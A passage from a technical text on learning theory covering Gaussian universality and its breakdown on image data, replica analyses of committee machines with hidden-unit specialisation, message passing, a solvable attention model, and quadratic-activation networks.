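For the squared loss, the result can be written compactly. Take the eigenvectors of the student's covariance matrix as directions in feature space. Let ωⱼ be the variance of the features along direction j, and tⱼ the part of the label's variance that a linear function of that direction explains. Let t₀ be the variance that no linear function of v explains. The expected squared error is then

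[t₀ + Σⱼ tⱼ (ν/(ωⱼ + ν))²] / (1 − g), with g = (1/n) Σⱼ (ωⱼ/(ωⱼ + ν))²,

where ν solves n = λp/ν + Σⱼ ωⱼ/(ωⱼ + ν).

On average, the student learns the fraction ωⱼ/(ωⱼ + ν) of the target along direction j. At ν = 1, this is 91% for a direction of variance 10 and 9% for one of variance 0.1. As n grows, ν falls and the student also learns directions of lower variance. The factor g is the feedback factor from ridge regression. Setting every ωⱼ to 1 recovers the earlier formula.

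To apply the model to real images, Loureiro and colleagues estimated the covariances by averaging over the entire data set. The teacher that labelled the images is unknown, but this does not matter for the squared loss, because the formula depends only on the variance of the labels and their covariance with each student feature. Every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels therefore gives the same prediction.

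### Tests on images

Loureiro and colleagues trained students on random subsets of each data set and averaged the errors over 10 runs. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs.

| Data and task | Student features | Loss | Error measured | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 784 pixels; 1,953 random features; 1,953 scattering features; a kernel | Squared, λ = 0.01 | Squared error | Close, including the peak |
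| Fashion-MNIST, worn above or below the waist | 2,352 hidden units of a trained network | Squared, λ = 0.00001 | Squared error | Close |
| Artificial CIFAR10-like images, labelled by a network | Hidden units of a trained network | Logistic, λ → 0 | Wrong labels | Close |
| Real CIFAR10 in grey, animal or not | 1,024 pixels | Logistic, λ = 0.01 | Wrong labels | Poor |

The scattering transform is a fixed sequence of filters designed for images, and the kernel is the limit of infinitely many random features. For the Fashion-MNIST test, Loureiro and colleagues took the features from a three-layer network after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data, and retrained only the last layer. The formula followed the learning curve at each stage, although training changed the features considerably. After 200 passes, they varied along only 380 directions instead of 2,352.

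The fits are good, but the formula used the same images and labels it was tested on. The Fashion-MNIST network had also trained on the full data set, so its features depended on the test images.

The agreement can also fail when the training set size n approaches the size of the full data set, with the formula predicting an error that is much too low. For telling 8s from 9s, with 7,000 images in total, the predicted error fell to zero as n approached 7,000, while the real error levelled off. The fictitious teacher reproduces all 7,000 labels exactly, and a student with enough examples can recover it, but no such rule remains exact on new handwriting.

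### The same student, measured differently

On MNIST, the formula fails if one measures the error by counting wrong signs instead of averaging squared errors. When Loureiro and colleagues made this change for odd and even digits, they still trained with the squared loss, so the weights were the same, but the predicted and measured curves no longer agreed.

This is because the two errors depend on different properties of the score, the weighted sum w·v/√p that the student computes for a fresh input. The expected squared error depends only on the score's mean and variance and on its covariance with the label, so any distribution with the same values gives the same error. The fraction of wrong signs depends on how much of the score's distribution lies on the wrong side of zero, which can differ between distributions with equal means and variances.

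For ridge regression, the trained weights depend on the data mainly through the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix. Random matrix theory shows that the relevant averages of these are the same for many Gaussian and non-Gaussian distributions. This result does not apply to losses such as the logistic loss. On real CIFAR10 images, with 2,048 training examples, the distribution of the scores differed from the predicted one, especially in the tails.

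Yet the formulas for Gaussian data held for the logistic loss on the artificial images. A generative network had produced these images from 100 independent Gaussian numbers, and another network had labelled them. Testing the formulas on realistic-looking generated images is therefore not enough, since the features of such images can behave more like Gaussian variables than the features of real images do.

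### Why many weak contributions give a Gaussian score

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is nearly Gaussian if none of them dominates. Excess kurtosis, which measures the weight of a distribution's tails and is zero for a Gaussian, shows how fast the sum approaches a Gaussian. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the squared weights sum to 1, the excess kurtosis of the score is that of one feature times the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. Features that are +1 or −1 have an excess kurtosis of −2, so a thousand equal weights give the score an excess kurtosis of −0.002. If a single weight carries half of the variance, the score's excess kurtosis is about −0.5, even when many features share the other half.

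Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a general theorem. They call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the score of a fresh input is asymptotically Gaussian for all of them. For independent features, the vectors of bounded length whose largest entry tends to zero form such a set. They prove that, in the proportional limit, the lowest training loss over a bounded set of weights inside the domain is the same as for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance.

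The features must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the loss and penalty must satisfy mild continuity and growth conditions. The label may depend on a fixed number of weighted sums of the features, but the weights in those sums must also lie in the domain of Gaussianity. The loss need not be convex, whereas earlier proofs for dependent features, such as the one by Hu and Lu for random features, required strong convexity.

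The central limit theorem is not enough to prove the theorem directly, because the trained weights depend on the training examples. The scores of those examples are therefore generally not Gaussian, even when the inputs are. For a convex loss, as in the perceptron, each training score is the proximal operator applied to a Gaussian variable. Saeed and Montanari prove the theorem by gradually rotating the data matrix from Gaussian to real features and bounding how much the lowest training loss changes along the way.

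Two data sets with equal covariances can have the same training error and different test errors, so proving that the test errors match requires further conditions. One sufficient condition is a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge, provided both errors converge in the Gaussian model. Another is that weights with a different test error always have a clearly higher training loss. For networks that can fit the training data exactly, a weaker result covers the lowest test error among all near-perfect fits.

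Two counterexamples show why the weights must stay in the domain of Gaussianity. In the first, each input has a single nonzero entry, +√p or −√p at a random position, and every weight must be +1/√p or −1/√p. The score is then always +1 or −1, so its average absolute value is 1, whereas Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give 0.80. In the second, the input entries are independent and equal to +1 or −1, and the loss is zero when the score is +1 or −1. The student can reach zero loss by putting all its weight on one entry. With Gaussian inputs, it cannot reach zero loss once there are enough examples.

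Random features and neural tangent features of Gaussian inputs satisfy the conditions for suitable sets of weights. In simulations with 200 examples, a non-convex loss and 100 repetitions, both kinds gave nearly the same training and test errors as their Gaussian replacements. But the condition on the weights is hard to check for photographs, and it fails when concentrating on one non-Gaussian direction helps the student.

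### Classes that differ along a non-Gaussian direction

A student has such a reason when that direction separates the classes. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, analysed this case exactly. Each input is a sum of fixed vectors with random coefficients, called factors:

x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and the eₖ are independent symmetric noises of variance 1. A fixed number of factors are informative, with sₖ > 0. The rest have sₖ = 0 and carry no information about the label.

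For a new input, the score combines the informative factors with an independent Gaussian term. The uninformative factors can have almost any distribution, because the student spreads its weight over many of them and their weighted sum becomes Gaussian. There are too few informative factors for this to happen, so their distributions can affect performance. Mai and Liao proved that a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances gives the same training and test performance if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian.

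An example with one informative factor shows the size of the effect. Let s = √2 and let the noise e be +1 or −1. When y = 1, the factor equals 2.41 or 0.41, so its sign always gives the correct label. A Gaussian factor with the same mean and variance has the wrong sign 7.9% of the time. The student's score also contains Gaussian scatter from learning on finite data. The table gives the errors for different amounts of this scatter, measured relative to the student's weight on the factor.

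| Scatter (standard deviation) | Error with ±1 noise | Error predicted by the Gaussian replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 15.9% |

The Gaussian prediction overestimates the error of a well-trained student and underestimates it for a poorly trained one. It is almost right near a scatter of 0.5, but only by coincidence, so agreement at one sample size is weak evidence that the Gaussian replacement is valid.

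Non-Gaussian factors also change which loss is best. Earlier work had proved that the squared loss with the best penalty λ is optimal for Gaussian mixtures. Mai and Liao simulated 800 examples in 200 dimensions with two informative factors. The logistic loss did better than the squared loss at its best λ when one of these factors had ±1 noise, but not when both had Gaussian noise. A student trained with the squared loss uses only the class means and covariances, so it cannot exploit the gap between the classes that ±1 noise creates.

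Experiments on Fashion-MNIST with 512 training images then tested the theory. For classes 4 and 5 (coats and sandals), the most informative directions have strongly skewed distributions. Accuracy on the real images differed markedly from accuracy on the matching Gaussian mixture for the squared, logistic and squared hinge losses, and the squared loss did worse than the other two. For classes 3 and 7 (dresses and sneakers), the informative directions are closer to Gaussian. The real and Gaussian accuracies were much closer for these classes, and changing the loss made little difference.

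### A corrected formula on MNIST pixels

A formula can keep the non-Gaussian part of the score instead of replacing it. The trained weights vary from one training set to another around a mean vector μ. According to *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, the score of a fresh input is approximately

μ·x + τz,

where z is a standard Gaussian number and τ measures how strongly the weights fluctuate. The fluctuations involve many small contributions and give a Gaussian term. The mean vector points towards whatever helps to predict the label, so μ·x can have any shape. The score is Gaussian only if μ·x is. The equations for μ and τ resemble those for Gaussian data, but they average over the actual joint distribution of inputs and labels.

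The MNIST test used raw pixels, with the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. It compared the corrected formula with two Gaussian approximations. The first kept the real data but treated the score as Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. The second replaced the images with Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Both gave clearly wrong classification errors, while the corrected formula followed the measured error as the penalty varied. The scores of the real images were visibly non-Gaussian, perhaps partly because each class mixes two digits.

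In a simulation with bimodal features, treating the score as Gaussian overestimated the error, while replacing the data with Gaussian data underestimated it. The results differ because replacing the data also changes what the student learns.

The corrected formula has a weaker mathematical basis than the theorems for Gaussian data, because its derivation relies on a conjectured extension of Gordon's comparison to non-Gaussian inputs and assumes that the weights fluctuate like Gaussian variables. But it agrees with Mai and Liao's proved equations for factor mixtures and explains why ridge regression is an exception. If the label is a linear function of the input plus independent noise, the squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, even when the score is far from Gaussian.

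The Gaussian replacement fails when the student's mean weights form a non-Gaussian combination of features and the loss or the error measure depends on more than that combination's mean and variance. Correlations between pixels do not cause the failure, because the covariance matrix accounts for them, and non-Gaussian individual pixels are not enough to cause it.

### Forecasting a curve before seeing the data

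To forecast a learning curve, one would need the covariances from somewhere other than the data set in question. A small pilot sample estimates them poorly. If all the true eigenvalues equal 1 and the sample has as many examples as features, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread from 0 to 4. With ten times as many examples as features, they still range from 0.47 to 1.73. Putting these values into the formula gives the curve for a different problem. On MNIST, Loureiro and colleagues found that the predictions got worse as they estimated the covariances from fewer images.

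Their experiment with artificial images comes closest to a forecast. They estimated the covariances from a million generated images, then trained students on new ones. This works because the generator supplies unlimited data, which is not available in practice.

For ridge regression, the theory does support a more modest prediction, an estimate of the test error from the training set alone. As before, the training error is a fixed fraction of the test error, here (1 − D/n)², where D = Σⱼ ωⱼ/(ωⱼ + ν) is the effective degrees of freedom. D can be estimated from the training inputs, and dividing the training error by the fraction then gives the estimate. Statisticians call this method generalised cross-validation. It estimates the error at the present sample size, but not how much the error would fall with twice as many examples.

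### Test data from another distribution

Exact formulas can also cover a change of distribution between training and testing, because they describe the trained weights and not only their error on one kind of data. In the ridge regression model, the student's weights are (1 − λV)w* plus random scatter with no preferred direction, where w* is the teacher. Suppose that the test inputs have a different covariance matrix but the teacher stays the same. The excess error becomes

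(λV)² A + (q − m²) T,

where A is the variance of the teacher's noiseless output on the test inputs and T is the average variance of a test input's entries. Without a shift, both equal 1.

In the earlier example with α = 2 and λ = σ² = 0.25, the excess error was 0.175. If the variance of the test inputs doubles only along the teacher's direction, the excess error rises to 0.206. If it doubles in every direction, the excess error doubles to 0.35. Changing the labelling rule can raise the error about as much, even when the inputs stay the same. If a new teacher of the same length has an overlap of 0.9 with the old one, the student's excess error is 1 − 1.8m + q, or 0.34. In all these cases the training data, and hence the training error, are the same.

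Mai and Liao's theorem gives a similar result for classification. It describes the distribution of the trained student's score on any fixed input, so the test inputs need not come from the training distribution. It implies that, with the squared loss, a student trained on a factor mixture and one trained on the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances make the same fraction of mistakes on any given test set in the limit. With other losses, this holds only if the informative factors are Gaussian.

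Mai and Liao tested this kind of shift in their Fashion-MNIST experiments. They trained students on Gaussian vectors that matched the coats and sandals, then tested them on the actual images. With the squared loss, these students did practically as well as students trained on real images. With the logistic and squared hinge losses, the two groups performed differently. The test shows that a classifier can transfer from Gaussian to real data even when the Gaussian formula gives the wrong accuracy, since that formula also assumes Gaussian test images. The test does not cover the shifts practitioners usually worry about, such as a new camera or a different population. For those, one would need to know how the test distribution differs.

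## A few trained hidden units: when neurons specialise

In the models so far, training either left the hidden weights at their random starting values or moved them by a gradient step or two. In practice, training changes all layers together and continues for many steps. The replica method can describe the result if the hidden layer is narrow, with a number k of hidden units that stays fixed while n and d grow in proportion. The simplest such network has all its output weights fixed at 1:

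f(x) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d), with j running from 1 to k.

This is the committee machine. In its classic form, σ is the sign function and the output is the sign of the sum. The committee machine is an example of what statisticians call a multi-index model, a function that depends on the input only through a few weighted sums. The teacher has the same form as the student. Its weight vectors w₁*, …, wₖ* have length √d and are at right angles to each other, as independent random vectors nearly are in high dimensions.

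### Overlaps become matrices

Let h be the vector of the student's k weighted sums on an input, and h* the vector of the teacher's. On a fresh Gaussian input, these 2k numbers are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are overlaps:

Rⱼₗ = wⱼ·wₗ*/d and Qⱼₗ = wⱼ·wₗ/d.

The test error depends on the kd trained weights only through these two k × k matrices, which reduce to the perceptron's m and q when k = 1. With more units, the diagonal and off-diagonal entries can differ. If all entries of R are equal, every student unit resembles every teacher unit to the same degree. If the diagonal entries are larger, each student unit most resembles a different teacher unit.

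The training loss is no longer convex, even if ℓ is the squared loss. With k = 2 and noiseless labels, the student fits the data perfectly if its weight vectors are w₁* and w₂*, and also if they are w₂* and w₁*, since the order of the units does not affect the output. Halfway between these two solutions, both units have the weights (w₁* + w₂*)/2. Unless σ is linear, the fit there is imperfect, so the loss is higher than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex function. With ten units there are about 3.6 million equivalent orderings.

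### The replicated partition function

The replica calculation has the same steps as for ridge regression, but we now keep the conjugate variables. Let Wᵃ be the k × d matrix of copy a's weights, and define the overlaps

R(a) = Wᵃ(W*)ᵀ/d and Q(a,b) = Wᵃ(Wᵇ)ᵀ/d,

with conjugate matrices R̂(a) and Q̂(a,b). In this notation, the formula that Cui derives for general narrow architectures becomes

E Zˢ = ∫ exp{sβd (Ψ_trace + Ψ_entropic + αΨ_energetic)},

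where the integral runs over all overlaps and their conjugates. The three potentials are

sβ Ψ_trace = −Σₐ tr(R̂(a)ᵀR(a)) − Σ tr(Q̂(a,b)ᵀQ(a,b)),

sβ Ψ_entropic = (1/d) log ∫ dW¹…dWˢ exp{−(βλ/2) Σₐ ‖Wᵃ‖² + Σₐ tr(R̂(a)ᵀWᵃ(W*)ᵀ) + Σ tr(Q̂(a,b)ᵀWᵃ(Wᵇ)ᵀ)},

sβ Ψ_energetic = log E exp{−β Σₐ ℓ(h*, hᵃ)},

where sums over Q̂ include each pair a ≤ b once. The trace and entropic potentials together correspond to the entropic terms of ridge regression, and the energetic potential corresponds to its energetic term. The architecture enters only through the energetic potential, as an average over a few Gaussian numbers.

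Under replica symmetry, R(a) = R for every copy, Q(a,b) = q for two different copies, and Q(a,a) = q + V/β. For k = 2, the matrices R, q and V contain ten different numbers. If the hidden units are interchangeable, each matrix has one value on the diagonal and one off it, which leaves six numbers for any k.

As β → ∞, the proximal operator becomes a minimisation over k variables:

P(ω) = the h that minimises ℓ(h*, h) + ½(h − ω)ᵀV⁻¹(h − ω).

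The saddle-point equations can then be written as

λVR = α E[(P(ω) − ω)(h*)ᵀ],

λV = I − α E[I − P′(ω)],

q − RRᵀ = α E[(P(ω) − ω)(P(ω) − ω)ᵀ],

where ω is a Gaussian vector with covariance q, its covariance with h* is R, and P′ is the k × k matrix of derivatives. These are the perceptron's three equations with matrices in place of numbers. The averages run over 2k Gaussian variables, which makes them slow to compute numerically once k exceeds a few units.

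Replica symmetry requires the copies to be alike, but the hidden units within each copy can differ. A specialised student can therefore satisfy it, as long as we number the units in the same order in every copy. For a committee machine that minimises a non-convex training loss, replica symmetry is an assumption. Cui justifies it mainly by the very good agreement between its predictions and numerical experiments in most of the settings studied. For the Bayes-optimal student, we again don't need to assume it.

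### Two units

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, calculated the Bayes-optimal error for two sign units. The teacher computes two weighted sums, s₁ and s₂, and gives the label 1 if both are positive, −1 if both are negative and 0 if their signs differ, which happens half the time.

The sum and the difference of s₁ and s₂ show why this is hard to learn. Let

t = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2,

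which are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1. The label is the sign of t if |u| < |t|, and 0 otherwise. It depends on the size of u but not on its sign, because exchanging the two units changes only that sign. The average of yx therefore points along w₁* + w₂* and contains no trace of w₁* − w₂*.

With few examples, the student can estimate only the average direction, and its estimates for the two units are identical. Even if it estimated this direction exactly, its best guess at the label would be wrong for 25% of inputs, compared with 50% without any data. Its mean squared error would be 1/6, down from 1/2.

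To do better, the student must find the difference direction, and it can do so only by amplifying a small initial overlap δ. Given a rough estimate of u, a label that indicates a large or small |u| helps to improve the estimate. In the equations, each round of inference multiplies δ by αc, with

c = the average of (E[u² | label, current estimate of t] − 1)².

The factor c measures how much a label reveals about the size of u, and it increases as the estimate of t improves. If αc is below 1, the overlap shrinks back to zero and the two units stay alike. If αc is above 1, the overlap grows and the units specialise, each aligning with a different teacher unit.

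Aubin and colleagues found the transition at α ≈ 2.04. Solving the equations there gives c ≈ 0.49 and a mean squared error of about 0.27. The error does not jump at the transition but falls quickly afterwards. Simulations with d = 10,000, averaged over ten data sets, matched the predicted curves on both sides of the transition.

Specialisation helps only if the activation σ is nonlinear, because with a linear σ the output depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Gabrié and colleagues accordingly describe a committee machine below the threshold as no different from a linear model such as the perceptron.

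### Two units with weights of plus or minus one

If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the student can recover the teacher exactly from a finite number of examples per input dimension, α. The two weight vectors contain 2d bits and each label carries at most 1.5 bits, so no method can recover the teacher below α ≈ 1.33. Aubin and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal error drops to zero at α ≈ 1.54.

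Approximate message passing needs more data. Its units specialise at α ≈ 1.58, where its error begins to fall faster, but it recovers the teacher only above α ≈ 1.99. There is therefore a hard phase here, as in the ±1 perceptron, and the units specialise within it.

### Many units and a much larger hard phase

Larger committees have a hard phase even when their weights are continuous. Aubin and colleagues studied this in the limit where d goes to infinity first and then k, so that k/d is still zero. The number of examples needed is then proportional to the number of weights, kd, so the relevant ratio is α/k.

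In this limit, the sum of the teacher's k signs is itself Gaussian. Suppose that the student has learned the average of the teacher's weight vectors, and let q measure how far each unit has specialised, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The overlap between the summed outputs of student and teacher is

(2/π)(1 − q + arcsin q),

and the error is the arccosine of this overlap, divided by π. At q = 0 the error is 0.28. Aubin and colleagues define it as half the mean squared error of the optimal prediction. In terms of wrong labels, the best guess is wrong for about 21% of inputs.

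The formula also shows why specialisation cannot begin gradually. For small q, the overlap increases only in proportion to q³, because the linear terms cancel, while restricting the weights to those with a given q reduces the entropy in proportion to q². A slight specialisation therefore lowers the free entropy at any α/k, but a strong one can raise it. A second maximum of the free entropy appears at α/k ≈ 7.17 and becomes the higher one at α/k ≈ 7.65. At that point q jumps from 0 to about 0.93 and the error falls from 0.28 to about 0.20, or from 21% to 14% wrong labels. With more data, the error decays as 1.25k/α.

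Message passing starts near q = 0 and stays there while α is proportional to k, so its error remains at 0.28 however large α/k is. Aubin and colleagues concluded that it needs α of order k² to specialise. A committee of 100 units could in principle specialise with about 765 examples per input dimension, but message passing needs on the order of 10,000. No efficient algorithm was known to do better, and they took this as strong evidence that none exists.

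| Committee with sign units | Data suffice for the transition | Message passing makes the transition | Change in the optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, Gaussian weights | α ≈ 2.04 | α ≈ 2.04 | Continuous |
| k = 2, ±1 weights | α ≈ 1.54 | α ≈ 1.99 | Jump to zero |
| Large k, Gaussian weights | α ≈ 7.65k | α of order k² | Jump from 0.28 to 0.20 |

Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula behind these values by extending the interpolation argument for the perceptron to matrix overlaps, but their proof relies on a technical assumption that they left unproved. Their result about the overlaps also requires giving the student a small amount of extra information about the teacher's weights, because the data alone cannot determine which student unit corresponds to which teacher unit.

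### The activation decides whether the error jumps

The type of transition depends on the activation function σ. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) compared sigmoidal (S-shaped) activations with rectified linear units, for students with the same architecture as their teacher. The transition is continuous for rectified linear units at every k, but discontinuous for networks with more than three sigmoidal units. In those networks, poorly performing unspecialised states compete with specialised ones even when the training set is very large.

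The entropy argument for large committees suggests a reason. A sigmoidal function such as erf is odd, like the sign function, so its expansion in Hermite polynomials has no quadratic term, and the benefit of slight specialisation is again of order q³. The expansion of the rectified linear unit has a quadratic term, which gives a benefit of order q². The entropy lost by specialising is also of order q², so the benefit can exceed it once there are enough examples, and specialisation can grow from zero. If this explanation is right, a wide committee of rectified linear units does not have the barrier that traps message passing at q = 0.

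### Message passing step by step

The message-passing thresholds come from an exact description of the algorithm. The version below, generalised approximate message passing, searches for a minimum of the training loss. For a Bayes-optimal student, posterior means and variances replace the proximal operator and the ridge penalty.

The algorithm keeps a vector ŵ(r) of current estimates for the k weights attached to each input coordinate r. It also keeps a vector fᵢ for each example i and a k × k matrix V. Each round has four steps.

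1. **Predict.** Compute ωᵢ = Σᵣ xᵢ(r)ŵ(r)/√d − Vfᵢ for each example. The first term is the student's current weighted sums. The second removes the effect that example i itself had in the previous round, so ωᵢ approximates the sums of a student trained without it.
2. **Compare with the label.** Apply the proximal operator and set fᵢ = V⁻¹(P(ωᵢ) − ωᵢ). This is the correction that the label implies.
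3. **Collect the corrections.** For each coordinate, compute b(r) = Σᵢ xᵢ(r)fᵢ/√d + Aŵ(r), where A is α times the average of V⁻¹(I − P′(ωᵢ)) over the examples.
4. **Update.** Set V = (λI + A)⁻¹ and ŵ(r) = Vb(r).

The subtraction in the first step makes an exact analysis possible. Without it, each example would keep reacting to its own earlier influence, and the errors would become correlated in complicated ways. With it, ωᵢ is Gaussian in the limit, and so is the scatter in b(r):

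b(r) = R̂w*(r) + Gaussian noise with covariance q̂.

Each b(r) is thus a noisy measurement of the teacher's k weights at coordinate r. The k × k matrices R̂ and q̂ depend only on the current overlaps.

State evolution is the resulting recursion. The present values of R, q and V determine the distribution of ωᵢ. Averages over this distribution give R̂, q̂ and A, and these give the next values:

V = (λI + A)⁻¹, R = VR̂, q = V(R̂R̂ᵀ + q̂)V.

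Once the overlaps stop changing, these are the replica equations. Multiplying out the first gives λV = I − VA, and VA equals α E[I − P′]. The last gives q − RRᵀ = Vq̂V, which equals α E[(P − ω)(P − ω)ᵀ] because q̂ is α times the average of fᵢfᵢᵀ.

### Fixed points have zero gradient

The fixed points of the algorithm are also stationary points of the training loss, as Cui shows in a short calculation. When nothing changes from one round to the next, the first two steps give

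P(ωᵢ) = ωᵢ + Vfᵢ = Σᵣ xᵢ(r)ŵ(r)/√d,

so the output of the proximal operator is the student's actual vector of sums, hᵢ. Since P(ω) minimises the loss plus a quadratic term, the derivative of that total is zero, and hence fᵢ = −∇ℓ(hᵢ). The last two steps give

(λI + A)ŵ(r) = Σᵢ xᵢ(r)fᵢ/√d + Aŵ(r).

The terms with A cancel, leaving

λŵ(r) + Σᵢ xᵢ(r)∇ℓ(hᵢ)/√d = 0.

The left-hand side is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights at coordinate r.

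The replica equations of a non-convex problem often have several solutions. Given this result, those that do not have the lowest loss may describe other stationary points, such as local minima in which training could end.

### What follows for gradient descent

If gradient descent starts exactly at one of these points, it stays there. The calculation does not show whether gradient descent reaches the point from a random start, whether the point is a minimum or a saddle, or which of several solutions gradient descent selects. Message passing and gradient descent can have exactly the same fixed points and still converge to different ones.

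Aubin and colleagues point out that the training landscape must have spurious local minima in the hard phase, where message passing fails, but that it may also have them where message passing succeeds. In the Bayes-optimal problems studied up to then, gradient-based methods had not been seen to reach a lower error than message passing, even when the trained network had more hidden units than the teacher, but this had not been proved in general.

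A theory of gradient descent itself must follow the weights through time. If training reuses the same examples, the equations involve overlaps between the weights at every pair of times. Gabrié and colleagues report that by 2023 such equations existed for the perceptron but were hard to solve numerically, and that nobody had extended them to deeper networks. Online learning, which uses each example once, is much simpler to analyse because ordinary differential equations for R and Q are enough.

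The online equations also describe a student with more units than the teacher, in which case R is a rectangular matrix. For sigmoidal units, Sebastian Goldt and others found in 2019 that the effect of the extra units depends on whether training adjusts the output weights. If the output weights are fixed, only as many student units as the teacher has can specialise usefully. The others add noise, and the test error rises with each extra unit. If training also adjusts the output weights, several student units can align with the same teacher unit, and the output weights combine them so that their errors average out. With two teacher units and five student units, for example, the surplus units then improve the prediction.

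### Attention: position or meaning

The same equations cover other architectures with a few trained directions, such as a denoising autoencoder that combines a direct connection from input to output with a narrow hidden layer. Cui reports that each part learns a linear method when trained alone, but together they give a nonlinear and more accurate denoiser.

A second case is attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different words. Each word, or token, is a vector of d numbers. An attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all tokens in the sentence, using weights it computes from those tokens. The layer adds a fixed positional vector p_ℓ to the token at position ℓ to indicate word order.

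Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single such layer. In the simplest version, with one trained vector w, token ℓ has the score

h_ℓ = (x_ℓ + p_ℓ)·w/√d,

and the weight of token m in the average for token ℓ is proportional to exp(h_ℓ h_m). In a sentence of two tokens with scores 1 and −1, each token gives 88% of the weight to itself. If both scores are 1, each gives half the weight to the other.

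The student can use these scores in two ways. In positional attention, w points along the positional vectors, so the scores depend mainly on a token's position, and the layer combines tokens in much the same way in every sentence. In semantic attention, w points along the teacher's vector w*, so the scores depend on what the tokens contain, and the attention weights change from sentence to sentence. The order parameters distinguish the two cases because they include the overlaps of w with each positional vector and with w*.

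The teacher in this model combines tokens partly by position and partly by content, and the student minimises the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, plus a ridge penalty. The sentence length stays fixed while n and d grow. Cui and colleagues found that the training loss has a positional minimum and a semantic minimum. The positional minimum has the lower loss until the sample ratio passes a critical value, which depends on the teacher's mixture. The semantic minimum then has the lower loss, and the test error of the best-fitting student drops abruptly. The semantic minimum may require more data because the student has to estimate the d unknown entries of w* from the examples, whereas the positional vectors are the same in every example.

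They also compared the layer with a linear model that can combine tokens only by position. Attention had the lower test error once it had enough data to learn the semantic solution. With less data, its ability to respond to content gave it no advantage.

The transition resembles the one in a large committee, because two solutions compete and the better one changes at a threshold. But the transition is in the global minimum of a non-convex loss, so a layer that starts near the positional solution could remain there above the threshold. The formula also assumes replica symmetry. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors, so the model has no grammar, and the "meaning" of a token is just its projection onto w*.

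## Many hidden units with a quadratic activation

The committee machine has a fixed number of hidden units, but many practical networks have hidden layers about as wide as their input. Here the width k grows in proportion to d, so the hidden layer has on the order of d² weights. According to the replica formulas in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel methods reach the Bayes-optimal error on a target network of this width when n is proportional to d. Kernels still learn only a quadratic approximation when n is proportional to d², while trained networks can do better. In this section n therefore grows like d², and α stands for n/d².

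Exact formulas on this scale first became available for networks with the activation z².

### The output is linear in a matrix

The network is

f(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ [(wⱼ·x)² − ‖wⱼ‖²]/d, with j running from 1 to k.

Subtracting ‖wⱼ‖² makes the average output zero. Let W be the k × d matrix whose rows are the weight vectors, and define

S = WᵀW/√(kd) and X = (xxᵀ − I)/√d.

Then f(x) = Tr[XS], which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of X and S. The output is quadratic in the weights but linear in S, and X is known from the input. Each training label is therefore a linear measurement of the teacher's matrix S*, and training amounts to linear regression with an unknown matrix instead of an unknown vector. The only constraints are that S has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most k, and the rank constraint has no effect if k is at least d.

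The same rewriting shows a limit on what the student can learn about the teacher's hidden units. For example, units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)², which equals 2x₁² + 2x₂². Units with weights (√2, 0) and (0, √2) compute the same function. In general, rotating the hidden units into one another changes W but not WᵀW. Even unlimited data determine only S, so fitting the data does not require the student's units to specialise by aligning with individual teacher units.

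The network also cannot represent anything beyond a quadratic function of the input. Any cubic or higher-order parts of the target act as label noise, just as every nonlinear part did for random features with n proportional to d. This problem does not arise in the results below because the teacher also has a quadratic activation.

### Why weight decay favours low rank

The sum of all squared weights is the trace of WᵀW, so the usual penalty becomes

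λ‖W‖² = λ√(kd) Tr S.

Since S has no negative eigenvalues, its trace equals its nuclear norm, the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Statisticians use this norm as a penalty when they look for a low-rank matrix.

A case with d = 2 shows the effect. Leaving out the centring and the scale factors, the output is

ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂²,

where a and c are the diagonal entries of S and b is the off-diagonal one. Suppose that the teacher has a single hidden unit with weights (1, 1), so that a = b = c = 1. The student sees two examples, the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (1, 2) with label 9. The first gives a = 1, and the second then gives c = 2 − b. S has no negative eigenvalue if ac ≥ b², which allows any b from −2 to 1. All these matrices fit both labels.

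The trace is 3 − b, so it is smallest at b = 1, which gives the teacher's rank-one matrix. Ridge regression on the products x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² would instead penalise the sum of the squared entries of S. That sum is smallest at b = 2/3 and c = 4/3, which gives a matrix of rank two. This matrix predicts 1 on the new input (1, −1), where the correct output is 0.

The 2 × 2 case shows why. For a matrix with trace t, the condition on the eigenvalues is (a − c)² + 4b² ≤ t². The allowed matrices form a solid cone, with t as the height and the rank-one matrices on the surface. The training data restrict S to a slice through the cone. Unless the slice is horizontal, its lowest point, which has the smallest trace, lies on the surface. Minimising the sum of squared entries instead selects the point of the slice closest to the tip, which can be inside the cone. Larger matrices behave similarly, and the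 smallest trace often belongs to a matrix with many zero eigenvalues.

### Formulas for the training and test error

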